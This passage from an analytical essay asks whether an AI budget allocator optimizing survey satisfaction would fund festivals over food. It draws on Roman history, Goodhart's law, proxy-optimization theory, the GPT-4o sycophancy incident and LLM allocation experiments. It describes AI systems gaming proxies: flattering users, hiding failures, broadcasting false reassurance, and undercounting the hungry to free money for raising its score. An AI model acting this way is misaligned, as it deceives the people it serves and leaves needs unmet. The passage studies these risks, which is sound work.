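Some Romans saw the games as a tool of government. In the 160s the orator Fronto praised the emperor Trajan for understanding that the grain supply and the shows held the Roman people. Fronto said that handouts win over only the people on the grain list, one at a time, while shows win over everyone. This is the distinction between private and public goods, which Samuelson put into equations almost eighteen centuries later.

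In *Bread and Circuses* (1976), the French historian Paul Veyne argued against the idea that the games were a plot to distract people from politics. Rich men in Greek and Roman cities paid for games, baths and banquets long before there were emperors. Veyne thought they gave mainly to display their rank, and because their fellow citizens expected it. An emperor's games similarly displayed his majesty. Veyne also objected that the idea of a plot assumes ordinary people would have fought for a share of power if nobody had entertained them. In his view, most people in most societies leave government to others as long as it is tolerable.

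The order of events supports Veyne. Tiberius moved the election of magistrates from the people to the Senate in AD 14, about a century before Juvenal wrote. Popular elections no longer took place in any meaningful sense, so chariot races are not needed to explain why Romans lost interest in them.

Crowds at the games also protested at times. During a grain shortage in AD 190, spectators at the races shouted against Cleander, a powerful minister whom they blamed for it. They then marched on the villa where the emperor Commodus was staying, and Commodus had Cleander killed. A few years later, the historian Cassius Dio heard a crowd at the circus chant against another civil war. Protesting could be dangerous. According to the historian Josephus, when spectators begged Caligula to cut taxes, he had the loudest of them put to death.

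The circus may have entertained people who would otherwise have complained, but it also brought them together in front of the one man who could act on their complaints. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that such gatherings matter because people at a public ceremony learn something and also see everyone else learning it. A man who grumbles about bread at home doesn't know whether his neighbours would back him, but he finds out when a stadium full of people is shouting about it.

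### Football, fiestas and elections

Researchers have tried to measure whether entertainment makes people more supportive of their governments. Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Hyunjung Mo reported in 2010 that a win for the local college football team in the ten days before an American election gave the party in office an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote. Politicians don't decide football results, so voters seemed to be rewarding incumbents for a good mood they hadn't caused. In a separate survey during a college basketball tournament, fans whose teams did unexpectedly well were more likely to approve of President Obama. The effect disappeared when interviewers first made people aware of the results.

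Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes argued in 2015 that the football result was probably a false positive, meaning a pattern that arose by chance. If a win makes voters content with whoever is in office, it should help both a Democratic governor and a Republican senator seeking re-election in the same county on the same day. They found no such effect. The supposed benefit to incumbents was also larger in counties where people cared less about college football, and professional football, which is more popular, had no effect. Healy and colleagues replied that critics should consider all the evidence together, including the basketball survey. Still, the football result is too fragile to rely on, and even the original estimate was small.

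There is better evidence that festivals distract people from politics. In 2014 Fowler and Matthew Atkinson studied Mexican saints' days that happened to fall close to an election, and found that they lowered turnout by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. People may have been busy or tired, so the finding doesn't show that festivals make anyone accept a bad government, though a politician who expected to lose might still welcome the lower turnout.

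Sport may also calm people by reducing violence between them, which is good even if no one is better fed. Emilio Depetris-Chauvin, Ruben Durante and Filipe Campante, who also co-wrote the Ramadan study, compared African countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with countries that narrowly missed out. The countries that qualified had less violent conflict over the next six months. In surveys taken just after an important win by the national team, people identified less with their own ethnic group and were more willing to trust people from other groups.

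None of this research directly tests the fear that hungry people in the town will stop asking for food because the council has cheered them up. Evidence for that effect is weak and would be hard to find, since researchers would have to estimate how many complaints people would otherwise have made.

### What complaints are for

Even if a festival calmed people and left them no worse fed, the relief office would lose information it gets from their discontent. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that organizations constantly slip into doing their work badly, and that they find out when people leave or complain. Hungry residents can't switch to another relief office, so the office has few ways besides complaints to learn that it is doing badly.

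Amartya Sen has used famine to show how much it can matter when a government hears no complaints. During China's Great Leap Forward, from 1958 to 1961, local officials reported enormous harvests, and there was no free press or opposition party to contradict them. According to Sen, the government believed at the height of the famine that it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Tens of millions of people died. Fear silenced people in that case, but a government would be just as ignorant if entertainment kept them from complaining.

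The town can lose information in the same way on a small scale. Suppose its relief office gets an average of 20 complaints a month about food, or 30 when a supplier sends short packages, and investigates in any month with 25 or more. If residents complain independently of one another, the office will catch the problem in about 84% of the months with short packages and investigate needlessly in about 16% of the others.

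If the festival puts everyone in a good mood and halves complaints, a month of short packages produces an average of 15 complaints, and the chance that the office investigates drops to about 1%. An office that knew about the festival's effect could start investigating at 13 complaints instead. It would then catch the fault 73% of the time, with needless investigations in 21% of normal months. That recovers most of what the festival had hidden, but not all, because chance affects small numbers more. An office scored on how few complaints it receives would have no reason to make the change.

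This argument applies only when people are unhappy about something the allocator could fix. After a flood, a vigil may comfort the bereaved without hiding any fault, provided they are not also angry about a broken flood wall. Even when the argument applies, complaints are an unreliable guide to need, because confident residents complain more than ashamed ones, and people who have been hungry all their lives may not complain at all.

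The council could also use the festival to gather information, by putting a desk in the square on founding day and asking people whether their packages had arrived. This might reach residents who would never visit the relief office. The most dependable remedy is for the office to weigh a random sample of packages every month, because it will then discover that they are short whether residents are angry or content.

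## Whether optimizing a satisfaction score widens the gap

Most of the evidence that satisfaction rises when people's needs are met comes from places where nobody chose budgets to raise survey scores. An optimizer may break that link by finding cheaper ways to raise the score than meeting needs. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people target it. For a satisfaction score, the size of the problem depends on what the score leaves out and how good the allocator is at finding ways to raise it.

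### What happens to things the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this worry mathematically. In the model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but resources are too limited for all of them to be high at once. She can't write down everything that matters to her, so she gives an AI system a proxy that names only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The system then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

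If this process converges, every unnamed attribute ends up at the lowest level it can reach. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The system could reduce that attribute slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a named one, which would raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have converged.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, and the site's true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because variety is hard to measure and well-being is even harder. The table shows one path the system could take, with invented starting levels and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

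| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so early checks would reassure the designers. Later the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls below where it started.

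Gains elsewhere can outweigh the harm from reducing an unnamed attribute, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for conditions under which a net loss is certain and can be arbitrarily large. One is that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a state that either requires more resources than are available or is very bad. (Mathematically, for any given level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact.) This holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that the value of putting slightly more resources into it falls towards zero. The other is that some unnamed attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage.

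In the town, the food of hungry children is an unnamed attribute if the survey covers only adults and the parents' answers don't reflect it. The allocator can cut its spending on them to zero, so the harm depends on what happens to a child when the town spends nothing. If schools and neighbours feed her, she will still have a fair amount to eat. She could have much less if the allocator can also hire the school cooks to cater for the festival.

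Adults who answer the survey are a different case, because their scores rise when they eat. The score includes their food but may give it too little weight. An allocator that underweights food still buys some, as the town's does when it pays for 700 packages, but not enough. The theorem about unnamed attributes doesn't cover this milder error, which is probably more common.

### When is the town worse off than before?

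In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that unnamed attributes fall to their minimum but thinks that compactness, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for when this is bad, is the wrong one. In one way, it is too weak, because it also holds in cases where optimizing the proxy improves things. In Neth's example, we care equally about happiness and beauty, but the proxy names only happiness. Compactness holds whether the world starts with 3 units of each or 2, and either way it ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than the first world's initial total of 6 but slightly better than the second's 4.

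In another way, the condition is too strong. It can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, but optimizing a proxy can do harm even then.

Neth proposes two replacements. "Minimal Balance" requires that at least one unnamed attribute is above its minimum in the best achievable world. When this holds, maximizing the proxy never leads to the best world, though it may improve on the present one. "Actual Balance" requires that some unnamed attribute is above its minimum now, and that any achievable world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. Then maximizing the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing.

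For the town, Actual Balance depends partly on what the previous council did. If the council fed every child, an allocator that lets the children's food fall to nothing may well leave the town worse off. But if the council stole the relief budget and fed nobody, an allocator that buys 700 packages and a festival is a great improvement.

Whether the condition holds also depends on values, so people can accept the same theorem and still disagree about whether it applies. Someone who puts needs first will think no festival could make up for leaving all the hungry children unfed, while someone who wants to maximize reported well-being may think a good enough festival could.

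These results describe where optimization ends but not how long it takes to get there. An allocator that changes a budget slightly each year might stay for a long time in the early stage, where the score and the true value rise together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest preventing the loss by making the system hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, or by having people keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. They prove that combining the two eventually reaches the best achievable world. Neth replies that this requires people to measure every attribute at some point, and that they would hardly need a proxy if they could do that. A more modest strategy is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even that can be hard, because if more people in the town go hungry in the month of the festival,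 the cause could be the festival or a bad harvest.

### Incentives for people and machines

Economists found a similar problem in contracts between people. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if two tasks compete for a worker's time and the employer can measure only one, a strong bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to neglect students' curiosity. The school may do better to pay a flat salary, because most teachers will then spend some time on both test preparation and curiosity.

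This solution relies on teachers caring about something besides their pay. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that people naturally take into account the consequences of doing what their community considers wrong, and that AI systems will need technical tools to do the same. A relief official whose bonus depends on satisfaction scores would probably still hesitate to stop feeding children, but an optimizer has no reason to hesitate unless its designers or training gave it one.

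An allocator can also spend too much on morale when the town values morale only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for reaching an intermediate step can keep an optimizer at that step. Suppose the relief office holds a rally to encourage its volunteer drivers before they organize a food delivery. A delivery scores 100 points but takes 50 days, an average of 2 points a day. If the designers also award 3 points for each day the drivers spend at a rally, the allocator will score highest by holding a rally every day and never delivering any food.

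### The town over several months

The festival's 1,000 points so far cover only one month. The effects of such events fade, so suppose that each time the town repeats the festival, it earns half as many points as the time before. The $30,000 would otherwise buy food for 300 people, worth 300 points every month.

The table compares a survey that reaches everyone with one that misses 500 of the 1,000 hungry residents. The second survey therefore covers 9,500 people and records only half the benefit of the 300 packages.

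| Month | Festival, everyone surveyed | Food, everyone surveyed | Festival, half the hungry missed | Food, half the hungry missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 950 | 150 |
| 2 | 500 | 300 | 475 | 150 |
| 3 | 250 | 300 | 237.5 | 150 |
| 4 | 125 | 300 | 118.75 | 150 |

With the complete survey, food becomes the better purchase in month three. The incomplete survey delays this to month four, so 300 people go without food for an extra month.

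The figure of 150 is for an allocator that hands out packages without regard to who answers the survey. If the allocator can identify the respondents, it will feed the 500 hungry ones first. The 700 packages it buys in festival months are enough for all of them, so everyone who goes unfed because of the festival is someone the survey misses. Feeding those people would not raise the score, so the allocator will choose the festival as long as it pleases any respondent.

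Fading also offers less protection if people enjoy the festival more after a break. If one month off restored its full effect, the highest-scoring plan would be a festival every other month. The $30,000 would then add an average of 650 points a month, compared with 300 if the town always spent it on food.

A more capable allocator might not need the break. If it can find a new spectacle each month that works as well as the first festival, the comparison is 1,000 to 300 every month, and it never chooses food. Over a year, 300 people would miss twelve months of food instead of two. An allocator that could only repeat the same festival would do much less harm, though its designers would probably consider it worse.

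Trying many options can also widen the gap by chance. Suppose the allocator tests twenty kinds of event, surveying 500 residents before each and 500 after. Each event actually raises satisfaction by 0.02 points for a month, too little to beat food. If answers vary as much as they usually do on a 0 to 10 scale, each measured change will typically be off by about 0.13 points in either direction. The best-looking event will therefore seem to add about 0.26 points on average. The predicted gain from repeating it will be 2,600 points, but the actual gain will be 200. Testing that event again before relying on the result would correct the error, and this second test becomes more important as the allocator tries more events.

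### A false sense of security

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) predicted that this kind of gap could grow across a whole society. Machine learning is good at trying many strategies and keeping those that work, which favours goals that people can measure quickly. Trial and error can raise someone's reported life satisfaction more easily than it can help them live a good life, because nobody can measure how good a life is soon enough to learn which strategies work.

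Christiano gives policing as one example. A system meant to reduce complaints and make people feel safer might begin by preventing crime. Eventually, he thought, it would do better by creating a false sense of security, for example by hiding police failures and suppressing complaints. Similarly, officials could design laws that only appear to address people's problems.

The town's allocator has a similar option because its budget also covers reassuring public messages. Suppose a $500 campaign tells residents that nobody in town is going hungry and raises everyone's satisfaction by 0.01 points for the month. A point of satisfaction then costs $5, compared with $100 through food. The campaign would also make well-fed residents less likely to ask whether the message was true.

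One objection is that people notice when a measure goes wrong and fix it. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a widely used method of optimization, once had a computer work out his diet. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up on the computer's suggestions, and nobody was harmed.

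Commenters on Christiano's essay made similar points about AI. Donald Hobson argued that a system that learns by trial and error has to get caught many times before it finds a trick that nobody notices. For example, people would soon notice if it reduced reported crime by making the report forms longer. Carl Shulman expected people with fairly trustworthy AI systems to use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media.

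Christiano agreed that people would correct bad measures for a while. But he thought that as the world became more complex, machines would have to find the corrections by trial and error, and that this search would also need an easily measured goal. The essay describes what he thought failure would look like, though he wrote in the comments that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

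The objection is convincing for mistakes like Dantzig's, which anyone can see before acting on them. It is weaker for satisfaction scores, because a false sense of security makes people less likely to look for a mistake. A town could still discover that people were hungry, but only if someone counted them separately from the survey.

### Chatbots that people approve of

AI developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so they have tested some of these ideas. In a 2023 experiment that Neth cites, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the gap directly. They treated one AI model's scores as the "true" quality of an answer and trained other models to imitate those scores. When they optimized a chatbot against an imitation model, its score from that model kept rising, while its true score first rose and then fell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example shows the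 same pattern, although the "true" scores in this experiment came from a model rather than from people's lives.

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update, whose rollout it completed on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

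OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive ratings. It had no specific test for sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, quotes its first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

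This case supports both sides of the argument about noticing. The ratings misled the developers, who overruled the people who had doubts. But within two days of the full release OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on the fourth day it began restoring the earlier version. A great many people were reading the model's answers, and flattery is fairly easy to spot in writing.

Other harms are harder for users to recognize. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or where the AI made moral judgments or personal decisions for them. The severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

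The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that went against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users seem to penalize only the harms they recognize. The comparison can't show that the risky behaviour caused the high ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

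Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when developers optimize for predicted approval. They designed 360 prompts to invite harmful answers of this kind and had a Claude model answer each one 32 times. They then selected the best answers using a preference model, which predicts how highly people will rate an answer. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmful answers by much. Optimizing a measure of approval therefore doesn't always widen the gap, at least when the measure reflects more than whether people liked the answer.

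### Ratings after a month

A rating given straight after a conversation may also differ from how people feel later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines this in a randomized trial of 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted one model's internal workings to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and seemingly eager for a relationship.

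After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had both tired of the warmer versions and come to like the colder ones more. This 62% drop over four weeks was slightly faster than the monthly halving in the town. A developer who relied on first impressions would greatly overestimate how much people enjoy the warmer versions later.

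People became more attached to the AI even as they enjoyed it less. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. About 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. A month of conversations with a warmer version had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health compared with a colder one. In a second trial, a single conversation with a warmer version had no effect on these measures either.

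If a festival works in the same way, the town may find it hard to stop. Suppose cancelling it would disappoint people enough to lower everyone's satisfaction by 0.02 points that month, or 200 points in total. By month three the festival adds only 250 points, but holding it also avoids that loss, so it is worth 450 to the allocator, against 300 for food. Food becomes the better choice only in month five, and the allocator holds the last two of the four festivals only because cancelling them would disappoint people.

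In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who had kept using the service more intensively reported lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people. These associations were small, and the study wasn't randomized, so loneliness could have led people both to see others less and to use the service more. The 63% who didn't answer again may also have differed from those who did.

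Together, the trial and the survey are better evidence that approval can fail to predict a benefit than that optimizing for approval causes harm. The trial found no benefit from warmth, and only the survey, which was observational, found lower well-being.

### From conversations to budgets

The most directly applicable finding is that people's ratings reflect only what they notice. A chatbot user who has picked up a false belief may give a thumbs-up, and a resident who wrongly believes that everyone in town has been fed may give a high score. The fall in ratings over the month also supports measuring satisfaction some time after an event as well as on the day.

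In one respect, a satisfaction score should work better for food than for conversation, because people know when they are hungry but may not know when they are being flattered. Sharma and colleagues found that ratings drop when users regret what happened, so a survey that reached every hungry resident would probably detect at least some of the harm.

However, chatbot users rate answers they received themselves, while most residents who rate the town's budget lose nothing when it cuts food. The chatbot studies therefore can't test the problem of adding up different people's scores, which would remain even if every rating were honest and well informed.

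An allocator also has far fewer chances to learn than a popular chatbot, which can collect a huge number of ratings in a day. A town that sets its budget monthly gets only twelve results a year, so its allocator would take a long time to discover which spectacles please people most. That protection disappears if one company runs the budgets of 1,000 towns and gets 12,000 results a year, or if the allocator tests its plans on AI models that simulate the residents' answers. Simulation would add a further gap, since the allocator would be optimizing for the simulated answers instead of the residents' own.

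Mistakes are also harder to reverse. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. The town can restore its food budget just as quickly, but if it does so in month three, 300 people will already have gone two months without enough to eat.

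## How AI systems divide budgets now, and how their objectives could be written

Researchers have tested AI models as allocators in simulations and paper exercises, where the models' choices don't affect real people. None of these tests makes a model choose directly between symbolic goods and material needs, so they are only indirect evidence about the town. They do show how models divide resources when their instructions leave the objective partly open, and how much the wording of a request can change the result.

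### Sharing out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) put 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in charge of sharing out work in a simulated community, with twelve smaller language models as the workers. Over about 100 rounds, the allocator received maths and general-knowledge questions and chose who should answer each one. Work counted as a benefit to whoever got it, as a job would for a person. But some workers were much better than others, so the allocator could get more correct answers by giving most of the work to the best few.

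The score multiplies efficiency by equality. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by their cost. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one person gets everything. The table compares the best and worst models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
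| Rule: choose whoever has had the least work | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose from the most efficient workers | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

All 20 models scored below the first two rules, and 15 scored below random choice. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour output over equality, and every model did divide the work less equally than random choice did. But the models weren't very good at raising output either. The most efficient model reached 69, against 122 for the rule that picked from the best workers. The models seem to have done both jobs poorly rather than been committed to output. One reason may be that they saw only the three latest turns at each step, which would make it harder to track who had been left out.

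The models' choices were also easy to shift. Limiting the length of their answers made the division less equal, and adding threats or temptations to the prompt made it more equal.

Equal shares are a poor guide to need. If the town gave each of its 10,000 residents $10, no hungry resident could buy a $100 food package with the money.

### The budgets of Spain and Germany

A test on national budgets is closer to a council's real choices. In April 2026 Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas comprising 72 budget lines. Each model produced six budgets per country, 48 in total.

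The table compares the models' averages with approximate real shares. The last column shows what each area would get if a model gave all 72 lines the same amount.

| Area | Average of the models | Real share | Equal amount per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 14–15% | 40–45% | 7% |
| Health | 19% | 28% | 15% |
| Employment | 11% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Housing | 8–9% | 2% | 10% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect public debate, in which the housing crisis and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions. That is plausible, but their test can't rule out two other explanations. The models may have been responding to the prompt for Spain, which mentioned both problems, though it also mentioned population ageing. They may also have been spreading money evenly across the listed budget lines, since their shares for housing and employment are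 close to what equal amounts per line would produce.

The last explanation matters for symbolic goods. If models tend to give every budget line some money, a relief office that lists "festivals" may have them funded only because they were listed. The office could test this by running the request again without festivals, or with festivals split into five separate lines.

Community and civic life, the area closest to symbolic goods, was one of the small areas, to which the models mostly gave between 1% and 5% of the budget. The models differed significantly in how much they gave it. An equal split across budget lines would have given it 7%, so there is no sign here that the models neglected needs to pay for civic life. The town's festival, by comparison, takes 30% of the budget.

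Real budgets don't reliably reflect need either. Pensions take a large share partly because governments promised them to people who paid contributions for decades, some of whom are well off. A country that spends 2% of its social budget on housing may be spending too little on homeless people. The comparison shows that the models divide budgets differently from governments, which could be an error or an improvement.

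Inconsistency is a clearer fault. When asked the same question six times, DeepSeek-V3 gave health between 7% and 24% of Spain's budget. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also proposed almost the same budget for Spain as for Germany, even though the prompts described different problems.

An official who approves a model's budget may not correct the model's tendencies. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite a 2024 experiment by Fisher and colleagues, in which people who talked to a politically slanted model shifted their budget choices towards its slant, whatever their own politics. An official could reduce this risk by writing down a budget before seeing the model's.

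### What models count as fair

Which division a model chooses as fair can depend on how the question is asked. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four earlier models to divide goods fairly among a few people. The models rarely proposed the most equal division, which people often prefer. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to pick the fairest option from a list, they consistently chose the most equal one.

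Rejecting equality isn't always a mistake. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's examples, two people share three goods. The most equal division gives each person one good worth 35 and leaves the third unallocated. A less equal division makes both better off, with goods worth 45 and 65.

Newer models can be stricter than people. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same puzzles that 150 people had answered. Each participant was one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. When asked whether their own share was acceptable, people said yes 73% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra said yes 30% of the time. Most of that gap disappeared when the question was whether to keep the share or swap with another pirate, where the figures were 31% and 26%.

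Han and colleagues also read the reasoning of three other models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, these models often checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total, or whether another pirate had got a better share. When asked about swapping, they usually considered only their own gain. Han and colleagues recommend that designers treat the wording as part of the system and have the model state which criterion it used.

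The pirates were judging their own shares, and none of them was hungrier than the others, because Han and colleagues deliberately left out need and merit. Their results are a reason for the town to state its objective explicitly, but they don't show how a model would treat hungry people if the town didn't.

### Survival and expression in simulated societies

Some simulations give AI agents needs of their own, so researchers could see agents neglect survival for something else. In Akkil, Kokku and colleagues' *Emergence World* (2026), ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days. Each has an energy level and an "influence" level. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero, and it can raise its influence by publishing blog posts or getting proposals passed at the town hall. The researchers ran the same town with four models, and once with a mixture of them.

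| Model running the agents | Survivors out of 10 | Public posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 249 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 281 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 12 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 360 |

Euronews (2026) reports that all of the GPT-5-mini agents died within seven days because they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. But they published almost nothing and never voted, so they weren't giving up energy for influence.

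The mixed town lost seven agents, but not necessarily because of its symbolic activity. It produced the most posts, and one resident placed 47 bricks in a monument to the dead, but the town also had a great deal of theft and arson, and agents could vote to remove one another. Public activity could even help agents survive, because they needed credits to restore their energy and could earn them by presenting their achievements to other agents, who voted on grants.

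In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had groups of five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds, with each agent needing 7 units of fish a round. Some groups could write laws and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75% of the groups with laws and 52.5% of those without, though this difference could be due to chance given the number of tests. When the lake could sustain only four agents, nobody starved in 2.5% of the groups with laws and 0% of those without.

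Starting the law-making groups with 100 units in a common treasury raised the figure under shortage from 2.5% to 27.5%. After the lake shrank, it was 7 units short each round, or at most 84 over the whole game, so the treasury could have fed everyone if the agents had fished carefully and agreed to share it. But all five agents survived in only 10 of 40 groups. The other groups failed because of overfishing and the way they voted. The game had no festivals or monuments to spend fish on, so it can't test the worry about symbolic goods.

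### Four objectives for the town

Since a model's habits are unreliable, the town has to decide what its allocator should maximize. It could subtract a penalty for each unfed person, multiply satisfaction by the share of hungry people fed, require a minimum level of needs to be met, or exclude the festival from the allocator's decisions. The table applies the first three to the town's two budgets, with total satisfaction for comparison.

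| Objective | Food only | Festival, then food | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction | 1,000 | 1,700 | Festival |
| Satisfaction minus 2 points per unfed person | 1,000 | 1,100 | Festival |
| Satisfaction minus 3 points per unfed person | 1,000 | 800 | Food |
| Satisfaction × share of the hungry who are fed | 1,000 | 1,190 | Festival |
| Satisfaction × that share squared | 1,000 | 833 | Food |
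| Needs floor | Meets it | Fails it | Food |

**A penalty for each unfed person.** This objective is a weighted sum. If S is the total gain in satisfaction, U the number of unfed people and w the penalty, the score is

S − w × U

The food-only budget scores 1,000 and the festival budget scores 1,700 − 300w, so food wins if w is more than about 2.33.

Few people could say whether the extra penalty for leaving someone unfed should be 2 points or 3, but the town can translate the penalty into a spending limit per person, which is much easier to debate. The festival costs $30 per point. Feeding one more person adds 1 point of satisfaction and avoids a penalty of w, so food takes priority over the festival as long as feeding that person costs less than $30 × (1 + w). A penalty of 2.33 gives a limit of $100. For residents of remote farms, whose food costs $3,000 each, the penalty would have to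 be above 99. A council that wanted to put food first up to $1,000 a person would set w at about 32.

The limit falls as the town grows. With 100,000 residents, the festival costs only $3 per point, and a penalty that used to protect people up to $3,000 protects them up to $300. Survey errors also shift the limit. An allocator that tests twenty events and accepts the best result at face value might credit that event with 2,600 points, and food would then need a penalty above 7.7. The council would have to keep adjusting the penalty to maintain the same protection.

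Designers multiply two scores so that a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other. This works when one score is close to zero, but the festival budget still feeds 70% of the hungry, and it wins because 0.7 × 1,700 is more than 1,000. Squaring the share reverses the choice. The festival wins again if the formula uses the share of all residents who have enough to eat, which falls only to 97%. The result depends on details that few people would think to argue about, even though the formula looks balanced.

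The work-sharing test has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues chose multiplication to penalize lopsided divisions, yet the rule that gave most of the work to the best workers scored higher than every model, even though its equality score was only 0.25.

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, found a similar problem when training simulated agents. The paper proposes a score, meant to guide automation policy, that multiplies people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability. Some of the agents learned to get a high score through heavy automation with little redistribution, which defeated the score's purpose. Kandasamy concludes that such a score needs a separately enforced minimum level of redistribution.

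Under a **needs floor**, the allocator feeds all 1,000 people first, whatever the size of the town or the festival's survey results, although feeding the last few people can become very expensive. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) recommends a related approach for AI in general, replacing optimization with "satisficing", or aiming for enough instead of the most possible.

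A floor depends on an accurate count of the hungry. If the town's count misses 300 of them, the allocator will buy 700 packages, record that it has met the floor, and spend the remaining $30,000 on the festival. This is the budget the floor was meant to prevent. An allocator that does its own counting would also have an incentive to undercount, because every hungry person it misses leaves more money for raising the rest of its score.

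The town could limit the allocator to food, shelter and medical care, and let residents decide whether to spend a separate fund on a festival, a monument or more food. The allocator would then have no reason to look for the spectacle that raises survey answers most per dollar. The council should also keep the allocator from controlling public messages. Otherwise it could still raise its score by telling everyone that nobody is hungry.

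This leaves the symbolic choice to the people it matters to, but someone still has to set the size of the fund. If the council moves $5,000 a month out of the $100,000, the town can hold a festival every six months, but 50 people go without food each month. The town avoids that conflict if the fund's money comes from elsewhere, such as charges on residents who value the festival.

AI could help run the fund. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) gave three open models 24 budgeting exercises in which about 75 people had voted on projects in areas such as culture, security, education and the environment. The models had to choose projects that won as much approval as possible within a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. They sometimes did at least as well when they saw only facts about the voters, such as age and education, as when they saw the votes.

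If an office skipped the vote and relied on a model instead, residents would no longer control the fund. The money would follow the model's prediction of what people like them usually want. The exercises also can't show whether the models put needs first, because an approval for a concert counted the same as an approval for a safer street.

### Checking for bread and circuses

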